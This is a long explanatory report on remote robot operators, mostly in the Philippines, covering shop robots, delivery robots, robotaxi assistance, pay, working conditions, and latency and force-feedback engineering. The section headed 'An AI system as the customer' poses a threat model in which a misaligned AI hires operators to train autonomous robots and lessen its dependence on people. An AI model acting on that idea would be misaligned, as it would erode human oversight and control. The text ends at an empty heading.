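# Remote robot operators: the cross-border labour market, its limits, and whether an AI could use it to build robot autonomy

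## What teleoperation is and how remote robot work is arranged

Teleoperation is the control of a machine by a person at a distance, through a communication link. Engineers developed it in the 1940s for handling radioactive material, and people now use it to operate surgical instruments, undersea vehicles, drones and shop robots. Because the link can cross a border, some robots in one country depend on workers in another. Recordings of that work help train the software meant to replace those workers.

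*Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines* (Rest of World, 2025) describes one such arrangement between Tokyo and Manila. In the back room of a Tokyo convenience store, a robot arm restocks the refrigerated shelves with bottles and cans. When it occasionally drops one, a worker in a Manila office about 3,000 kilometres away puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to pick it up with the arm. Around 60 young people worked in the office, monitoring robots in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores day and night. Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes the robots, and Astro Robotics, a Philippine company, employs the workers.

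### The control loop

The arm works without an operator for most of the day. Its cameras scan the shelves, and Telexistence's program, Gordon, compares the stock with past sales and chooses the next job, such as moving a product from point A to point B. Gordon also works out where to grip the bottle and plans the arm's path. When an attempt fails, Telexistence switches the robot out of automatic mode and an operator takes over through the internet.

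A loop then runs between the shop and the operator. A camera on the robot films the shelf, a small computer in the robot's head transmits the video, and the headset displays it in three dimensions. The operator sees the can lying on its side and moves a hand. The hand controls measure the movement and send it to Tokyo as a command, which a computer on the robot converts into a target for each joint. The motors turn, the camera films the result, and the loop repeats.

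Telexistence says its video takes at best 50 milliseconds to get from camera to display, including network delay. Operators wait longer than that to see the effect of their own movements, because their commands also take time to reach the robot. The company published the figure in 2022, when it still described the operators as its own employees, and it may not hold for the connection to Manila. Short delays matter partly because a picture that lags behind the operator's body movements can cause nausea.

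### Degrees of control

Under direct control, the operator commands every movement of the robot as it happens. The company Telexistence started out this way. In an August 2020 trial, an operator in its Toranomon office used a virtual-reality terminal to control a robot called Model-T in a FamilyMart in another part of Tokyo (Telexistence, 2020).

Once the arm is running by itself again, the worker returns to supervisory control, which means setting goals, watching the robot and stepping in when needed. Each operator in Manila supervises up to 50 robots this way, according to *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, Outsource Accelerator's summary of the Rest of World report.

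Shared control lies between these two, with the operator and software both shaping the movement. An operator might select a fallen bottle and bring the gripper near it while software lines up the fingers with the best place to hold it. Telexistence's robots already compute gripping points for different drinks when they work automatically, so much of the software needed for shared control exists.

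An intervention is an episode, such as the rescue of the can, in which a person corrects or takes over from a robot that was acting by itself. How often interventions happen is less clear. Telexistence called them rare in 2022, and South China Morning Post's *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan* presented remote piloting as a fallback for largely autonomous machines. Outsource Accelerator says the robots fail about 4% of the time, which could mean 4% of tasks or 4% of working hours. If the figure counts drinks, a robot that handles 1,000 a day, the maker's stated maximum, would need about 40 rescues a day.

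Two terms apply specifically to vehicles, remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a person advises a self-driving vehicle, which keeps control of its own movement. For instance, when a self-driving taxi stops behind a parked lorry, a worker at a screen confirms that the taxi may go round it, and the taxi's software steers. Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle from elsewhere, as when someone at a desk with a wheel and pedals drives an empty hire car to a customer's door. If the connection drops, a remotely driven car loses its driver, whereas software still controls a car under remote assistance.

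A policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into movements. Telexistence is training its newer robots to scan and bag shopping at the till, using policies that turn camera images into motor commands, according to *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store* from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A demonstration is a recording of a person performing a task, which developers use to train a robot. At Telexistence, operators make demonstrations by driving a robot through real tasks while one camera on its head and two at its wrists record the scene. Some people make demonstrations full-time. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee so that humanoid robots can learn to do it.

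### Who pays whom, and who keeps the data

A remotely operated robot can involve up to five parties: the owner of the site, the owner of the robot, its maker, a staffing firm and the operator. One company can fill several of these roles. In the Tokyo shops, the site owner is the store or its chain, which buys a service. Telexistence sells what it calls "robot-as-a-service", a phrase that normally means the customer pays for the work and the supplier keeps the machine, so Telexistence probably owns the robots as well as making them. It estimates that each robot replaces only one to three hours of human work a day. Telexistence has since begun piloting its shelf-stocking service in 7-Eleven stores on the same basis, promoting it as a way to save staff time.

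Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) reported that the staffing firm, Astro Robotics, had an exclusive partnership with Telexistence and more than thirty employees in Metro Manila by December 2023. The article described the work as still in its pilot phase. The firm recruits for full-time posts, and its advertisement *Robot Operator* offers work from Manila operating robots in Tokyo. Its founder, Juan Paolo Villonco, told Rest of World that the arrangement lets companies send physical labour offshore and lowers their costs. The shops have a second reason to use workers in Manila, because Japan is short of workers and has been cautious about admitting more from abroad.

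The store pays Telexistence, Telexistence pays Astro Robotics, and Astro Robotics pays the operator about what a Manila call centre would. The payment from Telexistence to Astro Robotics is an inference from their partnership and Astro's position as employer, but no other payer seems likely.

The data passes up the chain to the robot maker. Telexistence describes its fleet of restocking robots as a large-scale platform for collecting data, and it uses the data in at least two ways. In June 2025 Telexistence (2025) announced a partnership with Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds general-purpose AI models for robots. Telexistence supplies store robots and records of teleoperation. Physical Intelligence trains policies on those records so that the robots can recover without human help from errors such as a bottle rolling over inside the shelf. According to Telexistence's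 English announcement, the purpose is to turn the manual rescues into fully autonomous operation.

The recordings can also be sold directly. Telexistence's *Launching a Robotic Motion Dataset Generation Service in January 2026* announces made-to-order recordings of robot movement for manufacturers, start-ups and universities, priced by the hours of data and the complexity of the task. Neither announcement mentions paying the people whose movements are recorded. Owens (2026), in *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future?*, advises employers who film staff for robot training to agree in writing who owns the footage and whether the staff receive anything for it.

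The Tokyo arrangement ties one staffing firm to one maker, but newer suppliers such as Aktoria Robotics serve anyone with a robot. Two researchers with backgrounds at Carnegie Mellon University founded the San Francisco start-up in 2026, and it is building a pool of trained operators across the United States, India and Mexico. International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026) reports that robot companies use the pool when their own software falls short. Aktoria calls the service "Human as API". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use the services of another, and the name suggests that a customer's software can request a human operator like any other online service. The company claims that customers save at least half of what in-house operators would cost, but nobody outside the company has checked that figure.

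### Where the idea came from

Remote manipulators began as a way for American researchers to handle radioactive material from a safe distance after the Manhattan Project. In 1945, a company called Central Research Laboratories won a contract to build a manipulator for Argonne National Laboratory. Its design reached through the side wall of a sealed chamber, so that a researcher could stand outside and work normally. Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne, filed a patent in 1949 for a master-slave manipulator, in which a mechanical hand on the dangerous side copies the movements of a handle on the safe side. Goertz also recognised the value of coupling the two halves electrically, which allows them to be much farther apart than a steel linkage does.

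Marvin Minsky, a founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, proposed an economic programme based on the same device. In *Toward a Remotely-Manned Energy and Production Economy*, Minsky (1979) argued that cheap and versatile mechanical hands would make nuclear plants safer, advance mining and create new industries, and expected this to take 10 to 20 years. His better-known essay for the magazine Omni, *Telepresence* (1980), asks readers to imagine a jacket full of sensors and small motors that reproduces each motion of the wearer's arm, hand and fingers in mechanical hands elsewhere, and lets the wearer feel what those hands touch. Minsky thought a "remote-controlled economy" was possible by the twenty-first century with no more effort than designing a new military aircraft. ISPR's *Marvin Minsky (1927-2016) and telepresence* (2016) credits him with coining the word "telepresence",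 but his essay credits a friend, the futurist Patrick Gunkel.

In Japan, the engineer Susumu Tachi had a similar idea in the same year and called it telexistence. He later became chairman of the company Telexistence. Well before the Manila office opened, a Tokyo Metropolitan Government brochure described hypothetical convenience stores that stayed open around the clock, staffed by robots with operators in foreign countries. According to the magazine Logic, Tachi has also proposed a Japanese factory that never closes because workers in Nigeria, Japan and Mexico operate it in successive shifts. The same article contrasts Japan's interest in everyday service work with the American emphasis on work in dangerous places and the focus elsewhere on remote work by experts such as doctors.

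MIT Technology Review's *The Avatar Economy* (2012), by Matt Beane, then a doctoral student at MIT, makes the labour-market argument most plainly. Beane observed that no robot could do the varied work of a landscaper earning $8 an hour, but that a robot controlled by a low-wage worker abroad might. He named two technical obstacles: a connection as good as being there would need 160 megabits per second, and beyond about 1,800 miles the round-trip delay could confuse the operator. Manila is slightly beyond that distance from Tokyo, at roughly 1,860 miles, but Beane expected useful work to be possible at longer range and with a poorer picture. He warned that the legal, political and social obstacles might be greater than the technical ones.

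Beane also believed that such outsourcing could begin on a mass scale within a decade. Ten years and one month later, Robotics and Automation News (2022) reported that Telexistence had started mass production of robots for 300 stores. The work was close to what Beane had foreseen, but on a much smaller scale. In September 2026, AWS still put the company's deployments at just over 300 robots.

The economist Richard Baldwin added automation to the forecast. In his "globotics upheaval", workers in rich countries compete both with people abroad who work through telework platforms and with robots that need no operator. *Logic* criticizes Baldwin for overlooking the remote workers, who would also have to compete with AI for the same jobs. It predicted that software would do the routine work and a remote person would handle what the software could not, which fairly describes the Manila office.

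### An AI system as the customer

In all these forecasts, the customers for remote robot work are human businesses. AI systems can now plan long pieces of work and, with access to an account, pay for things, but most cannot handle physical objects. Could an AI system pay operators to move robots on its behalf? And since recordings of operators' work can train robot policies, would enough of that work produce robots that need no operators? Aktoria already sells something close to what the AI system would need, although its customers are robot companies that have their own machines. The partnership between Telexistence and Physical Intelligence is a commercial attempt to use operators' work to make robots autonomous at one narrow job in one kind of shop.

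Any AI agent that needs something done in the physical world might use such a service, and most of these tasks would be harmless. The concern is a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such aims can arise without malice, because training rewards behaviour that looks right to the developers, and a system can learn to produce that behaviour while pursuing something else. A misaligned AI depends on people's cooperation as long as they build the data centres, run the power stations and replace the broken parts. Capable robots that work without operators would reduce that dependence.

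## Who hires remote robot operators, where they sit and what they earn

Published figures account for only a few hundred people who operate or assist robots across a border, most of them in the Philippines. The true number is probably higher, because several companies keep their staffing private. The Philippines also lacks labour data detailed enough to identify people who support AI systems, as an economist said in Newsbytes.PH's *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (2026).

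So far, employers have mostly moved work abroad when a mistake would do little harm, as in picking up a dropped can, or when the operator only gives advice. People can also operate excavators and household humanoids over long-distance links, but these operators have mostly stayed in the same country as the machine.

### Shop robots

Operating the Telexistence robot arms in Tokyo is the clearest case of physical work that a company has sent abroad. Astro Robotics nearly doubled its staff in Manila between December 2023 and October 2025. Its operators earn roughly $250 to $315 a month.

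Outsource Accelerator's figure of 50 robots per operator is probably a maximum. If all 60 or so employees are operators and work 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at any hour, each covering 21 or 22 of the roughly 300 robots. The reported failure rate of 4% also makes 50 look high. If robots needed help for 4% of their working time, an operator with 50 working robots would on average have two needing help at any moment, but could use a headset to help only one at a time. The load would be lighter if the 4% refers to tasks and each rescue is quick.

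Villonco, Astro's founder, says that few people in Japan want to stack shelves and that those who do are expensive to hire. In 2023 the firm was training staff to develop virtual-reality software, and Manila Bulletin reported that it wanted operators to move up from shelf work into technical support, engineering and robotics research. The same article mentioned unreliable internet connections as a difficulty.

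### Pavement delivery robots

Delivery robots had foreign operators several years before the shop robots did. Kiwi Campus, later Kiwibot, used small wheeled robots to carry food to students in Berkeley, California. Moss (2018) reported that the company, which Colombians had co-founded, kept operators in Bogotá to monitor the robots in real time and sort out any problems. According to the San Francisco Chronicle in 2019, an operator marked the next points on the route every five to ten seconds and the robot steered itself between them, which let one person handle up to three robots. This method, called shared control, can work over a poorer connection than joystick steering.

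Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company, had roughly 1,000 delivery robots across the United States and Europe in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Its job advertisement *Head of Service Operations* describes teleoperators who watch over every drive from pickup to drop-off, around the clock and "at global scale", but does not name the countries they work in. Serve Robotics and Starship, which also have large fleets, keep people on call for robots that drive themselves most of the time.

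Some such pilots work in Davao, in the southern Philippines, where the outsourcing company Open Access BPO is hiring for an office through an advertisement titled *Delivery Robot Pilots*. Applicants need a high-school diploma, good written English and some familiarity with Google Maps. Experience with video games is a plus, and new graduates are welcome. The company does not name the client whose robots the pilots will guide.

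The finances of delivery explain why such a company would look abroad for operators. *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics* (Asplund), an interview with two of Coco's executives, bases the case for robots on the $50 billion a year that delivery platforms pay drivers and on a promised tenfold cut in cost. An American operator who earned a courier's wage and watched one robot at a time would use up most of that saving. To reach the promised cost, the company can hire cheaper operators or have each operator watch more robots, and hiring abroad is quicker.

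### Self-driving vehicles

Self-driving cars need fewer people per machine. Their makers have also disclosed more about the staff who help the vehicles remotely, because US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about those staff in February 2026. His office found in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that, of the seven, only Waymo had such staff overseas. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

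The other companies keep this work in the United States, and at least two of them employ the staff directly. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, has its remote specialists in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh, and they qualify for bonuses and company shares, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Tesla's remote staff work in Austin and Palo Alto. As a last resort, they can drive a stranded car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, which the other companies do not allow.

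Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it has about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes nearly 300 staff working 40-hour weeks, so Waymo may have about 150 in the Philippines, which would be more than twice the size of Astro's office.

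When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to any free agent with the right certificate, so no agent watches a particular car. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the vehicle or suggest a path around an obstacle. The exchange typically takes seconds, and the agent is then free to help another car. According to Waymo's reply to the senator, the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before the agent answers, and they can reject the agent's advice.

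The more demanding work stays in the United States, where a team of senior agents responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only this team can make a stopped car move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, and by February 2026 it had never done so outside training.

Critics doubt that advice and driving are so easy to separate. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the industry avoids the word to put off questions of accountability. An investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that examines transport accidents, gives this some support. It found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from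 a remote agent. Markey's office did not know whether the agent was in the Philippines. Wherever the agent was, the advice changed what the car did, and the car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the error.

Still, the distinction has affected where the jobs are, because an adviser can work with a delay that would be dangerous for a driver. Waymo can therefore hire advisers across the Pacific. The time difference also helps, since a day shift in the Philippines covers the evening and early night in California.

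### Excavators, warehouse arms and humanoids

BuilderX, which sells remote-control systems for mining excavators, has shown that a person in Poland can operate an excavator in Beijing, about 7,000 kilometres away. As of June 2026, however, none of its customers had moved operators abroad. The demonstration shows that the connection is good enough to operate the machine, but gives little evidence about whether a mine would trust it for a full shift, or whether the savings on wages would be significant compared with the cost of the machine.

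Demand for human operators in this trade looks likely to last. Shaolong Sui, BuilderX's founder, argues in International Mining's *BuilderX highlights the opportunity of remote control mining excavators* (2026) that digging is harder to automate than hauling. A haul truck follows a fairly predictable routine, while the ground around an excavator changes constantly. Sui sells remote-control equipment, so he has an interest in making this argument, but self-driving haul trucks are now common in mines and fully autonomous excavators are still rare.

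In warehouses, people mostly help robot arms through supervisory control. For example, when an arm cannot determine which parcel to pick, Plus One Robotics staff in San Antonio, Texas, look at a camera image and choose one, and the arm then makes the movement. This should be among the easiest robot work to offshore, since a short delay only slows the work slightly.

Humanoid robots have produced more demonstrations of remote operation than jobs for operators. RealMan Robotics, a Chinese company, linked a data-training centre in Beijing with a humanoid at an exhibition in Hangzhou, according to IMPO's *RealMan Conducts Cross-Regional Teleoperation Humanoid Demonstration 1,200 Kilometers Apart*. Both cities are in China, so the link did not cross a border. IO-AI Tech, a Shenzhen company founded in 2023, supplies teleoperation equipment. Gasgoo describes the company's system as a way to transfer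 human expertise to robots, and IO-AI Tech advertises it for more than 80 types of robot. Equipment that works with so many types would make it easier to move an operator from one employer's robots to another's.

1X, a California company with Norwegian roots, sells remote help to households. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000. When NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a 1X operator to do it through the robot. The operator can see inside the home, so 1X asks owners to approve each session and lets them put parts of the house off limits. This privacy problem, which doesn't arise in a stockroom, may slow the offshoring of household work even where the connection is good enough.

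Watney Robotics, a newer company that builds robots to speed up the construction of data centres, may already be using operators in Asia for heavier work. In 2026 it advertised for someone to lead its teleoperation and work with its "broad network of robot pilots" and a management team in Southeast Asia. The pilots are probably in the same region, although Watney does not say so. Part of their job is to teach the robots, so they may spend much of their time recording training data.

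### Pay

Employers rarely publish what operators earn. The table gives the available figures, with monthly pay converted to an hourly rate assuming a 40-hour week. Many Filipinos work 48 hours a week, which would lower the hourly rates by about a sixth. The last row comes from Kiwibot's *Robot Operations Technician*, an advertisement for part-time contract work in San Francisco.

| Job | Place | Published pay | Approximate hourly pay |
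|---|---|---|---|
| Shop-robot operator, Astro Robotics | Manila | $250–315 a month | $1.45–1.80 |
| Delivery-robot pilot, Open Access BPO | Davao | Up to 11,500 pesos (about $200) a month | Up to $1.15 |
| Delivery-robot operator, Kiwibot (2019) | Colombia | Under $2 an hour | Under $2 |
| Robot operations technician, Kiwibot | San Francisco | $20–25 an hour | $20–25 |

The San Francisco technician also does hands-on work, so the jobs are not the same. But a pay gap of more than ten to one leaves plenty of money for headsets, connections and a staffing firm's margin.

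A full-time shop worker on Japan's average minimum wage earns four to five times as much as an Astro operator in Manila. That minimum wage, as set in 2025, was 1,121 yen an hour, or about $1,300 a month at 150 yen to the dollar. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* puts it at nearly $2,400 a month, eight to ten times what Astro pays, but that figure looks far too high. Each operator also serves many shops, so lower wages account for only part of the saving.

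Astro's operators earn call-centre rates. They do not seem to earn a premium for working with robots, although the work requires more technical skill than older kinds of outsourcing. Waymo did not give the senator any pay figures for its Philippine agents.

### Working conditions

Operators' contracts vary more than their work does. Astro hires its operators full-time. Waymo's agents in the Philippines work through vendors, under Waymo's supervision, whereas Aurora and Tesla directly employ Americans to do similar jobs. Freelance operators could be worse off. Musñgi (2026) reports in *Remote work boom has a catch* that many Filipinos who work remotely for foreign clients lack the benefits and financial security of formal employment. None of the known robot employers in the Philippines hires operators as freelancers, but a platform that sold operators' time by the task might.

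Employers monitor remote operators closely. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and scores agents on accuracy and speed. An agent who makes a mistake is decertified immediately and must retrain before returning to live work. Every three months, Waymo also tests a random 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol. It bans personal phones from the operations floor. Aurora records each session under the specialist's user ID, and Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Most of this monitoring plausibly serves safety when the machine is a car or a lorry. It would be harder to justify for shelf-stacking, but the robots used there record the operator's movements anyway because the recordings are worth money.

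There is less evidence on isolation. The known operators in the Philippines work in offices with colleagues, so they avoid the loneliness of working from home. But the job can still be solitary. Aurora tells its specialists to avoid irrelevant conversation at their desks, and they work 12-hour shifts, day or night. Waymo's shifts last nine hours, and some run from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Waymo says it checks agents for mental overload and lets them log out for a break whenever they are tired. The employers wrote these descriptions of their own workplaces for a senator who was investigating them.

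Motion sickness mainly affects operators who wear headsets, and Outsource Accelerator lists it among the risks of the work in Manila. Its severity depends on how long an operator spends in the headset, but nobody has published those hours. An operator who only occasionally has to recover a can spends little time in one, far less than someone who makes training recordings all day. Waymo's agents work at ordinary screens, so they largely avoid the problem.

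Operators also have reason to worry that their jobs won't last, because their rescues help train the robots to work without them. Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, thinks people will remain useful in a mixed workforce of humans and machines. That may be true of the workforce as a whole, but individual operators could still lose their jobs when robots learn to do their particular tasks.

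### The case for and against offshoring

Employers' best argument is that the work would otherwise go undone or put someone in danger. Gioino (2026) cites a projection that Japan's working-age population will shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades, and Japanese firms name labour shortages as their main reason for automating. An excavator operator in an office is safe from a collapsing slope. But not all of these benefits require a foreign worker. The excavator operator is just as safe in an office in the same country, which is how BuilderX's customers use the system. And by Villonco's own account, the shortage in Japan is partly about price, because willing workers exist but cost too much.

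Remote work can also open jobs to disabled people. Motional, one of the seven companies that answered Markey, employs a few remote assistants who cannot get a driving licence because of a physical disability. In Tokyo, OryLab runs a café where people with severe disabilities serve customers through robots they control from home. In both examples, the operators and robots are in the same country. Employers could also open these jobs to disabled people abroad, but the Philippine employers have not published how many disabled operators they hire.

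In *Digital labour and development* (2017), Mark Graham of the Oxford Internet Institute, Isis Hjorth and Vili Lehdonvirta studied people in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa who found work through online platforms. Many valued the income, but a worldwide surplus of workers weakened their bargaining power, and intermediaries often kept them from learning who used their work or moving up to better jobs. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center in Manila similarly sees technology firms in "a race to the bottom" for cheap labour in the Philippines.

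How far these warnings apply to robot operators depends on how easily an employer can replace them. Waymo has to certify an agent for each type of request and requires upper-intermediate English, a clean driving record and retraining every six months. This makes experienced agents hard to replace and a centre slow to relocate. The Davao pilots are easier to replace. Their employer requires a high-school diploma but no outsourcing experience, so it could hire for the same jobs in many other cities, and it already pays less than Astro does in Manila. A customer who wanted robot operators quickly would find workers like the Davao pilots much easier to hire than agents like Waymo's.

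## How delay, bandwidth and distance limit remote control

When an operator in Manila moves a hand, they see the robot arm in Tokyo move a fraction of a second later. Part of that delay is the time light takes to cross the sea, which engineers cannot shorten. The rest, usually the larger part, comes from cameras, video software, networks and motors.

### Adding up the delay

Each step of the loop between the shop and the operator adds delay. If the camera takes 30 pictures a second, up to 33 milliseconds (ms) can pass before it records a movement. Software then compresses (encodes) the picture, and a radio link and optical fibre carry it to the headset, which decodes it. The operator needs about 200 ms to react, and the command then travels back over the same fibre and radio link to the motors.

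One-way latency covers a single direction, either video or commands. Round-trip latency here means the time between an operator's movement and the picture of its result, so it leaves out the operator's own reaction. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, which draws on more than 200,000 hours of robot recordings, gives a formula for it in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026):

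T_total = T_ctrl + T_proc + max(T_i) + T_video

T_ctrl is the time a command takes to reach the robot, and T_proc is the delay the control software adds. T_i is the response time of one part of the robot, such as the gripper. The parts move at the same time, so the formula uses only the response time of the slowest part the task needs. T_video is the delay of the returning picture.

Light travels through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A one-way signal therefore takes at least 15 ms to cover the roughly 3,000 kilometres from Manila to Tokyo, and at least 55 ms to cover the roughly 11,000 kilometres from Manila to San Francisco.

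*TeleMultiStream* (Lv, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured a median equipment delay of 66 ms from scene to headset, using three cameras on a wired local network. Encoding took about 4 ms and decoding about 6 ms. Most of the other 56 ms came from the camera, copying and sending pictures, and waiting for the display to refresh. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports that a 5G mobile connection adds 18 to 20 ms, apparently in one direction. The table combines these figures and assumes that the motors respond in 50 ms.

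| Stage | Manila–Tokyo (ms) | Manila–San Francisco (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, copying and display | 55 | 55 |
| Encoding and decoding | 10 | 10 |
| 5G link, video | 20 | 20 |
| Fibre, video | 15 | 55 |
| Operator's reaction | 200 | 200 |
| Fibre, command | 15 | 55 |
| 5G link, command | 20 | 20 |
| Motors | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **385** | **465** |
| **Round-trip latency, without the reaction** | **185** | **265** |

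Fibre accounts for about a sixth of the round-trip latency to Tokyo and two-fifths of the latency to San Francisco. Telexistence gives its video delay as 50 ms at best. The journey to Manila would leave only 35 ms of that for everything else, so the figure probably describes a connection within Japan.

### Why real links are slower

Cables rarely follow the shortest line, and data stops at routers and relay servers on the way. Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *From Canada to Japan*, had people in Ontario control a robot about 10,000 kilometres away. Light needs 50 ms for that distance, but latency averaged about 1 second and sometimes rose higher. The video travelled through Microsoft Teams and the commands through a relay server in Japan. Purpose-built software would probably have been much faster.

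The robot's own software can add more delay than sending a signal across an ocean. In *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026), the round trip averaged 563 ms, mainly because the program on the robot's controller checked for new instructions too rarely. *TeleopLab* (2025), which lets students use a laboratory arm remotely, cut the arm's motion delay from 500 ms to 10 ms. Filters that smooth out a shaky hand also add delay. The Maniformer team found that some take less than 0.01 ms to compute but make the robot trail the operator by more than 200 ms at certain speeds of movement. That is nearly twice the time light takes to travel through optical fibre from Manila to San Francisco and back.

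Small adjustments can therefore make up for a lot of distance. Lv and colleagues cut the delay of a single video stream from 80 to 66 ms by running the video chips in the robot's computer at their highest speed. The 14 ms they saved is almost as long as a signal takes to travel one way by fibre between Manila and Tokyo.

The network can still be the main source of delay. *Understanding and Mitigating Network Latency Effect on Teleoperated-Robot with Extended Reality* (Zhang, Liu and Kim, 2025) describes four set-ups that connected a headset and a robot arm in separate rooms through a cloud server in the same region. Network delay was the largest part of the total delay in all four.

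### What delay does to the operator

In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at MIT, studied people who controlled a simple manipulator through a delay of up to a few seconds. Their subjects made a short movement, waited to see the result, and then made another. With this move-and-wait strategy, a task predictably takes roughly as long as it would without delay, plus the round-trip latency multiplied by the number of waits. A job that takes 10 seconds without delay and needs five waits would take about 12.5 seconds with a latency of 0.5 seconds, and about 27.5 seconds with a latency of 3.5 seconds.

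Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether this held for a full robot arm. He created a 3.5-second delay by recording video on one machine and playing the same tape back on a second. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. All three adopted move-and-wait without being told to, and the time they took grew in proportion to the number of waits. The delay lengthened the final positioning most, because precise work needs many small moves. The students also found it hard to hold still during a wait, since even breathing could shift their hands.

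With delays of a fraction of a second, people usually keep moving but become slower and less accurate. MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, asked eight people to move a cursor onto targets with a mouse. When the researchers raised the lag from 8.3 to 225 ms, the average movement time went from 911 to 1,493 ms and the error rate from 3.6% to 11.3%. They fitted this law to the results:

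MT = a + (b + c × lag) × ID

MT is the movement time in milliseconds. The constant a is the fixed time that every movement needs, which came out at 230 ms. ID is the index of difficulty in bits. It equals log₂(A/W + 1), where A is the distance to the target and W is the target's width, so a far or narrow target has a higher ID. The constant b is the time each bit takes without lag, which was 169 ms. Lag is the round-trip latency in milliseconds, and c, which was 1.03, is the extra time in milliseconds per bit for each millisecond of lag. The law accounts for 93.5% of the variation in the averages.

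Moving a gripper 30 centimetres to a target 2 centimetres wide has a difficulty of log₂(30/2 + 1), or 4 bits. Without lag, the movement takes 230 + 169 × 4 ms, or about 0.9 seconds. It takes about 1.7 seconds with the 185 ms lag from the Tokyo budget and about 2.0 seconds with the 265 ms lag from the San Francisco budget, though 265 ms is slightly longer than the lags tested in the experiment. If the target were 10 centimetres wide, the difficulty would be 2 bits and the three times would be about 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. Lag adds the most time to precise movements because the formula multiplies it by difficulty.

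The law comes from tests with a mouse on a flat screen, but Ware and Balakrishnan's *Reaching for objects in VR displays* found that the same kind of formula describes reaching in virtual reality. Hand-tracking lag greatly affected performance, while head-tracking lag had little effect.

Robot tasks take longer than the law suggests because the operator must also turn the gripper to the right angle. In the Maniformer team's simulation, reaching a 2-centimetre target took about 13 seconds without added latency, 26 seconds with 200 ms added to the round trip, and 62 seconds with 800 ms. Each condition had only ten trials. Reducing latency below about 100 ms brought little further improvement. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people steering a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between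 200 and 300 ms.

Simple work is still possible with a long delay. In the test between Canada and Japan, 75% of the participants moved a bottle 40 centimetres with the distant robot, compared with 96% with one in the same room. The two robots differed, which may explain part of the gap. The participants, mostly students with little experience of robots, reported about the same workload for both.

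### Why force feedback can become unstable

Some control handles push back on the operator's hand with the force the robot meets. This helps when the operator cannot see whether a bottle has touched the back of the shelf, but if the signal is delayed, the feedback can make the robot shake.

Suppose the gripper hits a steel shelf and the latency is 100 ms each way. The operator feels no resistance for the first 100 ms, so they keep pushing and the robot presses harder. The force then arrives suddenly and throws the operator's hand back. The robot retreats 100 ms later, and the handle keeps pushing the hand back for another 100 ms after the gripper has left the shelf. When the push stops, the operator moves the gripper forward and it hits the shelf again. If each swing is larger than the last, the system is unstable. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) explains that hard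 surfaces are the worst case because a tiny movement against them produces a large force.

Engineers prevent this by making the system passive, meaning that it can never give out more energy than it has received and stored. Two passive systems stay passive and stable when connected. A shelf is passive, and a human arm usually behaves stably with passive equipment, so engineers need to make the link passive too. A plain delayed link is not passive, because power is force multiplied by velocity and the delay pairs the hand's present velocity with an old force. The link can therefore add energy that neither the operator nor the robot supplied.

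Robert Anderson and Mark Spong found a remedy in 1989 by treating the link like an electrical transmission line. Günter Niemeyer and Jean-Jacques Slotine developed it in 1991 into what they called wave variables. Their method combines the velocity v and the force F into two signals and sends those over the link:

u = (bv + F) / √(2b)  and  w = (bv − F) / √(2b)

The signal u goes to the robot and w comes back. The engineer chooses the constant b, which sets how heavy or soft the connection feels. The power F × v equals ½u² − ½w², so each signal carries its own energy. A delay stores that energy temporarily but cannot add to it, so the link remains passive.

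This distorts what the operator feels, so that a hard shelf seems softer and the handle more sluggish as the delay grows. Munir and Book (2001) say in *Wave-Based Teleoperation with Prediction* that wave variables keep a link stable at virtually any constant delay, but that performance falls quickly when the delay is long. A delay that varies, as it does on the internet, requires further changes to the method. Designers can also replace the force with a sound or a vibration, which cannot push the hand and so cannot start the swinging.

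### Bandwidth, jitter and lost data

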